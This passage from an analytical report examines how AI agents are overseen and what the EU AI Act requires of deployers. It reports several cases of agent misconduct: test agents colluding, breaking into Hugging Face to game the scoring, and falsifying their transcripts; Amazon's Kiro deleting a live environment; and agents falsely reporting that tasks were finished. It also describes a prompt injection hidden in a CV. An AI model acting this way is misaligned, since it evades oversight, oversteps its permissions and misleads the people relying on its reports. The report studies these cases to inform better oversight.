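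Using a stronger model as the checker did not help. In Codex and Qwen Code, the stronger model missed as many actions as before. In Claude Code it missed fewer, but only because it refused to answer, and Claude Code blocks any action when its checker gives no verdict. The original checkers seem to have needed information about the user's wishes more than they needed a stronger model. The recruiter could supply some of that information in one sentence, by telling the agent that it may read calendars and send invitations but may not change applicants' records.

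Outsiders can also try to hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, which is called prompt injection. For example, an applicant could hide a line in a CV that tells the agent to offer them the first interview. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against an OpenAI model in Codex with its own automatic review. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the models themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how good the checker is.

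### Small risks over 200 actions

A risk that is negligible for one action can be serious for a whole task. Suppose that each of the agent's 200 actions has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and that a check catches half of the harmful ones. Each action then has a 0.05% chance of causing harm that gets through. Assuming that the actions are independent, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through is

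1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

With no check, it would be about 18%. The table adds the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment. The 0.1% is an assumption, and real harmful actions may be harder to spot than the planted commands.

| Share of harmful actions caught | Chance that at least one gets through in a task | Expected number getting through in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 20 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 16% | 17 |
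| 50% | 9.5% | 10 |
| 89% (Anthropic's automated check) | 2.2% | 2 |

Real actions are not independent. An agent that has misunderstood how the database works may delete 15 records in a row, and a checker that accepts the first deletion will probably accept the others. If the average rates stay the same, this clustering means more tasks finish without harm, but the ones that go wrong do more damage.

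The check also blocks harmless actions. In 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, 100 tasks of 200 actions each would produce about 80 false blocks. If 20 of those 20,000 actions were harmful and the check missed 17% of them, it would correctly block about 17 actions, so about five in every six blocks would be mistakes.

### Alerts, stopping and undoing

If each of those blocks sent an alert to the recruiter, most of the alerts would be false, and the recruiter would soon learn to dismiss them. Anthropic therefore has Claude try another approach after a block, and asks a person to take over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is present, the process ends. But the person relies on the same checker for alerts, so they get none when it wrongly accepts an action.

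A stop button can only prevent actions the agent hasn't taken yet. If the recruiter's agent takes one action every two seconds, it finishes all 200 in under seven minutes. If the recruiter gets an alert at action 50 and reads it five minutes later, the agent will be finishing its last action. Stopping the agent partway can also create extra work. If it stops after sending 12 of the 20 invitations, somebody has to work out which applicants have heard from it and which rooms it has booked.

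Undoing an agent's action depends on keeping a copy of the earlier state. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval systems for coding agents in a setup that rolls back a blocked command and gives the agent the reason for the block. One system it compares, YoloFS, blocks nothing. After every command, YoloFS shows the agent a summary of the changes and lets the agent reverse them. In the test, the changes stay in a staging area until the agent hands over its work. The summary shows what a command did, so it can reveal a deletion that the command's wording concealed.

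But undoing works only for things the deployer controls. The employer can restore a deleted record from a backup, but it can't take back an email that disclosed one applicant's medical details to another. It would make sense to let the agent change a copy of the database freely, and to have it ask for the recruiter's approval once, before it sends the 20 invitations. The recruiter is also more likely to carefully read a single prompt showing all 20 names and times than 200 prompts about individual commands.

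Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, and it admits that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. Its own experiment suggests that few people check that carefully, especially late in a long session.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents an internal test of hacking skills, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

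Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could pass tasks they were unable to solve. Many of these tasks were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. The attack was pointless because OpenAI's scoring did not include the check that the agents were trying to get around.

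Monitoring OpenAI's staff for misuse would have found nothing wrong with their instructions, because the researchers had asked for an ordinary test. They had not tried to attack Hugging Face, and no outsider had taken over the agents.

An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of the unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. The agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, when the agents were breaking into its internal systems. OpenAI then began to stop the tests, and the next day it linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion. The alert and shutdown could limit further damage, but they came days after the main attack, and agents had already copied some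 private test data into a public dataset.

METR found that the agents had also successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. A deployer therefore needs logs that its agents cannot edit. Reading the logs is also difficult, and the investigators, who had about 1,300 very long transcripts, delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

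The incident shows that an agent can cause serious harm even when everyone who gave it instructions behaved properly. But it happened in a test of hacking skills with reduced safeguards, which is very different from booking interviews, and we can't use it to estimate how often office agents cause harm.

### Whose name is in the log

If the recruiter's agent signs in with the recruiter's account, the database records that the recruiter deleted the application. An investigator who later reads the entry may have no way to tell that an agent did it. The recruiter, who only asked for 20 interviews, may not be able to explain the deletion either.

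The employer can avoid this by giving the agent its own account. For each action, the log should then record the agent, the person who started it, the permissions it had and anyone who approved the action. As with the ranking tool, though, a recorded approval doesn't prove that the person considered the action before clicking.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the reputations of the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Approval prompts make this more likely because there is always a person who clicked "yes" and can be blamed.

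A dispute over an outage at Amazon shows how hard it can be to separate the user's fault from the agent's. In December 2025, a tool that customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, use to track their spending stopped working in one region in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, that the outage lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would.

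Amazon replied that the cause was "user error" in the form of misconfigured access controls, not AI, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. GeekWire quotes a senior AWS employee from the Financial Times report, who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention. Amazon disputes that there was more than one outage, saying that the second incident in the report did not affect AWS.

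The two accounts of the December outage are compatible, since the permissions could have been too broad and the agent could have made a destructive choice within them. As Amazon says, a person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show that a person would have chosen to. "User error" is also an odd description of a problem that involved the company's own permission system. Amazon afterwards required a second person's review for access to live systems, which suggests that the organisation, and not just the engineer, was responsible for the missing safeguard.

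A similar disagreement followed in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without logs that distinguish the agent's actions from the engineers'.

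Users can still be at fault. An employee who turns off every check on a live database to save ten minutes deserves some of the blame for what follows. But companies often design work so that turning off the checks is the easiest option. Several companies may also be involved, as one may have built the model, another the agent, and a third may have set the agent's permissions. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands problem" and argue that agents worsen it because each company knows things the others don't.

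### Rules fixed before the agent starts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that reacting to an agent's behaviour cannot be enough. If a person reviews every action, the agent saves little work, and if they review only the overall pattern, they see harm only after it has happened. The researchers therefore want much of the oversight to take place before the agent acts.

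Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email. It declines meetings for good reasons, such as when the time is taken or the topic seems minor. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would never have approved this pattern, but no single refusal reveals it, and an approval prompt for each meeting probably wouldn't have either.

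Baum and colleagues propose that the person delegating the work first write a "normative agenda." It states the purpose of the work, what the agent may and may not do, which values it should consider when the rules leave a choice open, and when it must hand a decision to a human. For the recruiter's agent, the purpose might be to arrange 20 interviews within two weeks. The agent could read calendars and send invitations, but not change records. It should find times that suit applicants with children or a disability, and ask the recruiter if two records conflict.

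After the agent finishes, the person inspects the results and revises the rules. The research leader, for example, might add a rule that students come first. The inspection needs reliable evidence, which the agent's own summary may not provide. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed that they had not.

An obvious objection is that nobody can foresee everything an agent might do. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, so a complete list of possible action sequences cannot exist. If the recruiter forbids deleting records, the agent may overwrite one instead.

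Baum and colleagues agree that a complete set of rules is impossible. The same fact can be a reason for an action in one case and against it in another, and people often discover what they care about only when they see it go wrong. They propose to keep revising the rules and to tell the agent when to stop and ask. This is reasonable, but a revision comes too late for the first student the agent turns away. Whoever writes a rule about when to ask also has to anticipate, at least roughly, what an unusual case will look like.

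A strict list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it blocks types of action that nobody foresaw, which a list of forbidden actions would let through. Under a strict list, the agent can neither delete a record nor overwrite it unless the list allows it. But the list will sometimes block something the agent needs, as happened in 21% of tasks in the permission test, and it cannot catch a harmful combination of permitted actions, such as the pattern of declined meetings. An employer would probably do best to use a strict list for actions it cannot undo, and looser rules with later inspection for the rest.

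Rules also have to constrain what the agent does. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but went ahead anyway. Baum and colleagues say that written rules need support from the agent's training, restrictions built into the agent, and barriers around it. If these measures cannot make the agent follow its rules, they argue, the organisation should not yet deploy it for high-risk work.

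Under the post *Article 14 at runtime* (2026) on a European Commission online forum, Remy Wehrung and Henri Sirkkavaara also debated how much to rely on advance rules. Wehrung argued that when an agent's series of actions causes harm, the first question is why anyone gave it all the permissions it needed. Sirkkavaara, who promotes a tool that checks agents' actions, replied that nobody outside the company deploying the agent can test the company's answer without a record of what the agent did with those permissions. Sirkkavaara called relying on the company's word "governance-by-affidavit". They eventually agreed that deployers need both the justification and the record. That seems right, although neither had data on how well the combination works.

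Advance rules also change who has to answer for harm. Under Baum and colleagues' proposal, whoever sets the rules must be able to explain them when something goes wrong, even if they did nothing blameworthy and could not have foreseen the particular action. In the Amazon case, this would move attention from the engineer who let Kiro proceed to whoever decided that an agent could delete a live environment without a second person's approval. In the employer's case, the recruiter would have to explain the request for 20 interviews, and whoever allowed the agent to delete applicants' records would have to explain that decision.

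## What the EU AI Act requires, and whether user monitoring meets it

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must build it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must assign suitable people to do so and must monitor how the system runs. In the running example, the provider is the software company that sells the ranking tool, and the deployer is the employer. The employer already logs prompts, blocks unapproved tools and trains its recruiters, so it needs to know how much of its duty those controls fulfil.

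### What the provider has to build

Article 14 sets out what the provider must do. In the European Commission's consolidated text, paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people ("natural persons") oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The aim, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For the ranking tool, the provider could build in a warning beside applications that the software had trouble reading, or instruct the deployer to have a trained recruiter reread them.

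Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

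Every listed ability concerns the system, its output or how the overseer handles that output. A log of what recruiters type into chatbots gives an overseer none of them.

Article 14 addresses users' conduct in one place, paragraph 2, which also covers risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". For example, the provider of a tool designed to rank warehouse workers can foresee that some recruiter will try it on managers. A record of who ran the tool for which job would reveal this misuse, so monitoring users has a small role in the oversight Article 14 requires.

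Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. Paragraph 5 makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, except in some areas such as policing and border control. Since that rule covers only one type of system, other deployers can presumably rely on people who supervise from outside the decision process, which Baum and Laux call being "on the loop". The ranking tool must still let an overseer reverse an individual ranking, but an employer that only samples past results would rarely use that ability in time to help an applicant.

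### What the deployer has to monitor

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, and paragraph 5 matters most for the employer. In the European Commission's *Article 26* text, that paragraph requires deployers to "monitor the operation of the high-risk AI system".

The rest of the Act's paragraph on deployer monitoring makes it hard for an employer's lawyer to argue that monitoring the people who operate the tool counts as monitoring its operation. A deployer must act if it has reason to think that use *in accordance with the instructions* may lead to the system presenting a risk. The duty therefore covers harm that occurs when every recruiter behaves correctly, as with the 200 wrong rankings. User monitoring looks for people who break the rules, and nobody broke them in those 200 cases. Article 14 describes monitoring a system's operation in almost the same words, and includes detecting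 "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance".

If the employer finds such a risk, it must suspend use of the tool and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The duties are stricter for a "serious incident", which the employer must report immediately, first to the provider. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the definition includes deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the employer's sample showed that the tool wrongly ranked older applicants three times as often as everyone else, and this amounted to unlawful age discrimination, the employer would probably have to report a serious incident.

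The later duties of reporting and suspension depend on what the employer knows. An employer that never reads a sample of its rankings will seldom have reason to consider anything a risk. Without a prior duty to monitor, the Act would reward that ignorance. Token monitoring is especially harmful because it undermines both later duties.

Deployers monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", so vague instructions weaken the requirement. An employer told to check 500 random rankings a month has a clear task, but one told only to "monitor performance regularly" could look at a dashboard of processing times and claim to have complied. Article 13 helps somewhat by requiring the instructions to state the accuracy that the provider expects and, where appropriate, how performance varies between groups of people. An employer that measures a 2% error rate can at least compare it with the provider's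 figure.

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs that the high-risk system generates, if they control them, for at least six months, or longer if other law or the system's purpose requires it. A complete archive of chatbot prompts does not meet this duty, because a different system produced it. If the employer keeps the required logs for only six months and discovers in September that the tool has misread foreign degrees since January, it may already have deleted the first rankings it needs to correct.

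### Competent overseers and AI-literate staff

Two training duties are easy to confuse. Article 26(2) requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people who "have the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. Article 4 concerns AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. It covers staff and others who deal with AI systems on a company's behalf, whether or not the systems are high-risk.

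An amendment in July 2026 weakened Article 4. Companies previously had to do their best to "ensure" a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now only have to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The employer can therefore meet Article 4 with a sensible course, even if some recruiters learn little from it.

Article 26(2) is stricter because the overseers must actually have the competence. A certificate from a one-hour course on chatbots is weak evidence that a recruiter can recognise a misread degree. It also doesn't give the recruiter the authority that the Article requires. The "necessary support" plausibly includes enough time. If the employer gives its two reviewers 108 seconds for each ranking and a proper reading takes five minutes, it would struggle to show that they have that support, however good their training.

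Article 26(1) is the clause that comes closest to user monitoring. It requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions, and much of this concerns what people do. For example, if the instructions forbid using the tool for apprenticeships, the employer could restrict who can run it, write a rule against that use and check the usage records. The Act requires user controls of roughly this kind.

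The table matches the controls from earlier sections with the deployer's duties.

| Control | Duty it can help to meet | What remains to do |
|---|---|---|
| General AI course | Article 4 | Give named people the job of overseeing the ranking tool |
| Rules on using the ranking tool, with checks on who runs it | The parts of Article 26(1) that concern staff conduct | Find errors that occur when everyone follows the rules |
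| Logging and inspecting chatbot prompts | None directly, though it may expose misuse | Everything that concerns the rankings |
| Blocking unapproved tools | None directly | Check the tools that the employer has approved |
| Decision review by trained recruiters who can override | Article 26(2), and Article 26(1) if the provider specified it | Find patterns across cases |
| Monthly check of randomly chosen rankings | Monitoring under Article 26(5) | Act on the results |
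| Procedure for reporting faults and suspending the tool | Reporting and suspension under Article 26(5) | Detect the faults |
| Keeping the ranking tool's own logs | Article 26(6) | Read them |

The employer's existing controls can therefore meet Article 4 and part of Article 26(1). They cannot meet the duty to monitor the system's operation. They meet the duty to assign overseers only if the training prepares particular people for that role and the employer gives those people authority over the tool.

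Article 26 also requires the employer to inform people, and neither kind of control fulfils this duty. Before using the ranking tool, the employer must inform workers' representatives and any workers it will affect, such as those applying for internal posts. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them.

### Must deployers carry out the provider's measures?

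Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 26 demands much less. They argue that providers must design for oversight and tell deployers what to do, but that deployers do not have to do it. They say the general duty to follow instructions "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms", and the duty to monitor requires deployers only to observe passively and to suspend use where risks arise. If they are right, the provider of the ranking tool could specify an excellent monthly check, the employer could ignore it, and neither would have broken the law.

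Gardhouse and colleagues cite Article 13(1) of the EU AI Act for the general requirement that deployers be able to understand and use a system's output. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions for use to include the human oversight measures from Article 14, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow those instructions. An employer that skips a check in the instructions therefore fails to meet its duty under Article 26(1).

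Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to decide how to use its own staff and money when "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". This is written on the assumption that the deployer will implement the measures, so it most naturally gives the deployer a choice about how to do so. An employer could decide which recruiter reads the monthly sample, for example, or pay an outside firm to read it. An employer could also cite this freedom as a reason to leave a measure out, but that is a less natural reading.

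Article 27 supports this reading. It requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, and to describe in that assessment how they implement human oversight measures according to the instructions. This requirement would make little sense if implementing the measures were optional.

Gardhouse and colleagues make a stronger argument about what happens when the instructions are poor. A deployer can follow only the measures the provider has specified, and providers have a commercial reason to keep the list short, because a tool that needs six full-time reviewers is harder to sell than one that needs "appropriate human supervision". Providers of AI agents may also be unable to say in advance what an overseer should look for. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the duty to monitor could amount to real-time auditing, depending on the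 instructions. "Passive observation" is therefore the least the clause could require, and some deployers will have to do considerably more.

The dispute is unlikely to reach a court soon, because Article 26 does not apply until December 2027. Until then, the employer would be unwise to rely on the lenient reading. Before signing the contract, it could instead ask the provider for oversight instructions specific enough to follow.

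### The exception for banks and insurers

Article 26(5) has an exception for financial institutions, such as banks, that are subject to EU rules on internal governance. They meet the monitoring obligation by complying with those rules. On its face, this lets a company follow rules on its own governance instead of monitoring an AI system, which is close to the substitution this report examines.

How much oversight is lost through the exception depends on the financial rules, which require quite a lot for credit scoring. Under the internal governance chapter of the European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on loan origination, banks should continuously monitor the quality of an automated credit model's output and correct problems. A bank that does this is checking the system, under a law other than the Act. The exception is meant to avoid overlap between the two sets of rules, according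 to recital 158 in the Act's explanatory introduction.

The exception applies to a type of institution, and its wording does not limit it to financial uses of AI. Suppose a bank buys the same ranking tool as the invented employer. Read literally, the exception would let the bank satisfy its monitoring duty for that tool by complying with rules on the governance of lending, which do not address whether software has misread a job applicant's foreign degree. A regulator could reply that the exception should not apply here because there are no overlapping duties to avoid. That seems the better reading, although the literal text favors the bank.

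Even on the literal reading, the bank must assign competent overseers under Article 26(2) and follow the provider's instructions under Article 26(1), including any oversight measures in them. It must also keep the tool's logs as part of its financial records.

It is less clear whether the bank must still report risks to the provider and suspend a dangerous tool. These duties are in the same subparagraph as monitoring, but the exception mentions only "the monitoring obligation". It would be odd if internal governance rules also replaced the reports, since the provider would not learn of a fault from the bank's internal files and so could not fix it.

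A bank that uses AI to score individuals' creditworthiness must also carry out the Article 27 assessment, which includes describing its human oversight. A bank that uses AI to rank job applicants generally does not have to, and neither does any other private employer unless it provides public services. The exception is therefore weakest in private hiring, where the Act has the fewest other safeguards.

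### Can software count as an overseer?

Articles 14 and 26(2) both require oversight by natural persons, so a company cannot assign the role to a second AI model, however accurate. Anthropic's automated check would not qualify, although it caught far more of the planted commands than the human testers did.

Software can still do much of the work. Article 14 mentions interface tools and measures built into the system, and an alarm that alerts a person when something looks wrong fits either description. Article 26(5) requires the deployer, usually an organisation, to do the monitoring, but does not say a human must carry it out. The employer could have software count the rankings each day, compare scores between groups and check whether errors are increasing.

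An alert contributes to human oversight only if it reaches someone who has been prepared for the role, can understand it and has time to act. Suppose an employer's monitoring software detects that a hiring tool has suddenly started ranking applicants with foreign degrees lower, and sends an alert to a mailbox nobody reads. The employer has arguably monitored the system, but no person has overseen it. If the alert goes instead to a recruiter who can suspend the tool for those applicants, the same software is part of human oversight.

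Human oversight becomes difficult when software acts faster than a person can read an alert. A company could respond to the legal requirement by adding an approval click that catches few problems, but the Act does not require this. It requires oversight that fits the system's autonomy and aims to reduce risk, so a deployer could have an automated check screen every action and have people review samples of what it allowed. Those reviewers would oversee both the automated check and the agent. They would also need authority to change the agent's permissions, because the actions they review would already have happened.

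### Human involvement and the high-risk class

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company cannot avoid these duties by having a person make the final decision. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a human reviewer does not change, so human involvement "has no effect" on whether the system falls under one of the Act's listed uses. The Commission treats human oversight as something the Act requires of high-risk systems.

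Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system from the high-risk class if its task is minor, for example if it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. Human involvement can help show that the task is minor, but adding a required human check does not by itself qualify a system for the exemption. A system that profiles people, which broadly means using personal data to evaluate them automatically, cannot be exempted.

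*Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026), a law-firm blog's account of the draft, gives examples that show how fine the distinctions are. Software that ranks applicants is high-risk, but software that only schedules interviews or only extracts information from CVs can qualify for the exemption. A system that writes job descriptions may qualify if a recruiter supplies the tasks and required skills, but not if it works out the required skills itself.

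The recruiter's agent in the previous section would probably be high-risk by these standards, because the recruiter asked it for the 20 best applicants and it therefore selects people. If it only booked rooms and sent invitations, it might qualify for the exemption. The Commission says that linked components, including agents that act together, count as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the agent into a scheduler and a summariser that are harmless on their own but together decide whom to interview.

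The draft also affects employers that use AI to monitor their reviewers. Software that looks for unusual patterns in past decisions could qualify for the exemption. But in one of the Commission's examples, a system evaluates a recruiter's decisions in light of the recruiter's personal characteristics, and that system is high-risk because this is profiling.

The guidelines still appear to be a draft in early December 2026. The Commission published them on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final version will not bind courts, and the Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

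Separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers are also promised in the draft. They would be the natural place to explain what "monitor the operation" means, but they do not seem to have appeared yet. Deployers do have a draft questionnaire for the Article 27 assessment. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published by the European Commission on 16 November 2026, invites comments on it by 15 January 2027. The questionnaire will help banks and public bodies, but not the invented employer, which is neither. In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, published its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) to offer practical recommendations until European standards are ready.

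### The draft standard on human oversight

The most detailed account of what Article 14 requires will probably come from a draft technical standard, prEN 18229-3. An earlier part, prEN 18229-1, was originally going to cover both logging and human oversight, but human oversight now has its own part.

DIN, the German standards body, published the draft in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its table of contents divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. The employer's monthly sample seems to belong to the first category, and an alarm about falling scores to the second. The contents also list separate entries for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state. These entries closely follow the abilities in Article 14(4).

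Some of the other headings address problems that the experiments on reviewers revealed. They cover testing for automation bias, the time available to react, overloaded overseers, and situations where a human cannot technically intervene in real time. A requirement to test for automation bias could improve on Article 14, which requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. The knee study showed that a warning does not stop reviewers from accepting wrong answers, so awareness is a poor substitute for measuring how many errors they catch.

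StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page says that the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it covers how providers build and document oversight. It also has a section on measures that the deployer implements, which may lead to better instructions for use that the employer would have to follow under Article 26(1). But the employer cannot meet its own duties by buying a tool that complies with the standard.

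The standard is not final either. According to DIN, the German consultation ran until 7 October 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies responsible for the standard, decided in October 2025 that AI standards can skip the final vote if the consultation has a positive result. If they skip the vote for this standard, comments from the consultation will have to wait for the next version, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and justify it by the urgent demand for standards.

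A final standard also needs a reference in the EU's Official Journal before providers gain its main legal benefit, a presumption that those who follow it comply with the matching requirements of the Act. The text therefore has a lot of influence, but the public cannot read it freely, since DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards bodies develop AI standards.

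### When the duties start, and what a breach can cost

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law adopted in July 2026, postponed them, partly because the standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU product law, including many medical devices.

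Some deployers may be exempt for longer. Under Article 111, a system already on the market before a cut-off date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. The Commission's draft guidelines still give this date as 2 August 2026, the original start of the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Article 26 may therefore not yet apply to a private employer that has used the same ranking tool for years. That depends on whether the provider's updates count as significant design changes, which the employer may not be able to tell from outside.

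Article 4 already applies. In December 2026, a company that has trained its staff but has no overseers for its ranking tool may be complying with every oversight-related duty the AI Act currently imposes on it. This could help explain why companies start with training and user controls, although they also have security reasons to do so. The Act's requirement for overseers does not apply until 2027, but other laws, such as the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, already apply.

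Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach of Article 26. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so one with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €600,000. When setting a fine, authorities must consider factors such as how serious the breach was and whether the company was negligent. These fines do not cover Article 4, so any penalty for neglecting AI literacy depends on national law.

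Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Suppose an authority asks the employer how it monitors its ranking tool, and the employer describes its prompt filters and blocked websites. If the answer implies that those controls check the rankings, the employer could face this fine in addition to any penalty for the missing oversight.

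### Ordinary office use

Most people who use AI at work will never use a system that requires human oversight under Article 14. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says that most AI systems pose limited or no risk, and the high-risk class is a closed list of uses. Asking a chatbot to shorten an email, translate a menu or find a mistake in a spreadsheet normally falls outside that list. A company that relies entirely on user monitoring for such work does not breach Article 14 or 26, though it may still want someone to check the chatbot's output.

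The classification depends on how a tool is used, though, and people can change how they use a general-purpose tool within seconds. A recruiter who has been polishing emails might paste five CVs into the same chatbot and ask for the best candidate. Data Protection Report warns that an organisation that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, or builds an agent to sift CVs, can become a *provider* under Article 25. It would then have the much heavier duties of a company that develops such systems, including technical documentation, a formal compliance assessment, and registration in an EU database.

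It is uncertain whether one recruiter's prompt is enough to turn an employer into a provider, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. The draft guidelines also treat the chatbot itself as high-risk if its provider markets it for almost any purpose and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones. A ban on hiring decisions in the terms of service does not change this if the provider's advertising shows recruiters using the product to choose candidates.

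Data Protection Report advises deployers to have policies and, ideally, technical controls so that they don't accidentally become providers. This is a good legal reason to log prompts and block tools. A filter that detects CVs could block the recruiter's request, or alert someone who can find out whether other recruiters do the same. The employer would then have to enforce a ban on the practice or treat the chatbot as a high-risk system and assign people to check which candidates it picks.

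## Oversight rules outside the AI Act

The AI Act's duties for hiring tools start in December 2027, but employers, banks and brokers are already subject to other rules on automated decisions. Some depend on whether a person took part in the decision, or on how well that person reviewed it. Others cover the model or employees' conduct. An employer whose tool gets 200 rankings wrong every month can therefore meet one set of rules and fail to meet another.

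### GDPR Article 22 and the presence of a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's explanatory introduction gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example, so the right can cover the automated rejection of a job applicant.

The word "solely" makes the rule depend on whether a person took part. Baum and Laux note that many lawyers read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. That alone would be very easy to satisfy, because Baum and Laux's definition counts even a recruiter who clicks "approve" without reading anything as in the loop.

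European data protection authorities ask for more. In joint guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, they warn that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. At the invented employer, a recruiter would have to open the application, understand the ranking and be able to change the applicant's place in it.

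The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had made the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications and knowledge. An employer in the same position would need evidence about its reviewers. Unlike a log of chatbot prompts, a record of which applications a recruiter opened, and for how long, could provide some of that evidence, although it is a form of user monitoring.

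### SCHUFA and the score that decides

A company can also split a decision in two, so that software produces a score and a person elsewhere acts on it. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

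The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. A lender usually can't explain how an agency calculated a score, and the agency would not have owed the woman that explanation if the lender alone had made a decision.

The judgment matters for the employer because its ranking could also count as the decision. If the recruiters read the top 500 applications and reject the other 9,500 unread, the ranking alone determines who is in the rejected group, which may include strong applicants. This is true however carefully the recruiters read the first 500.

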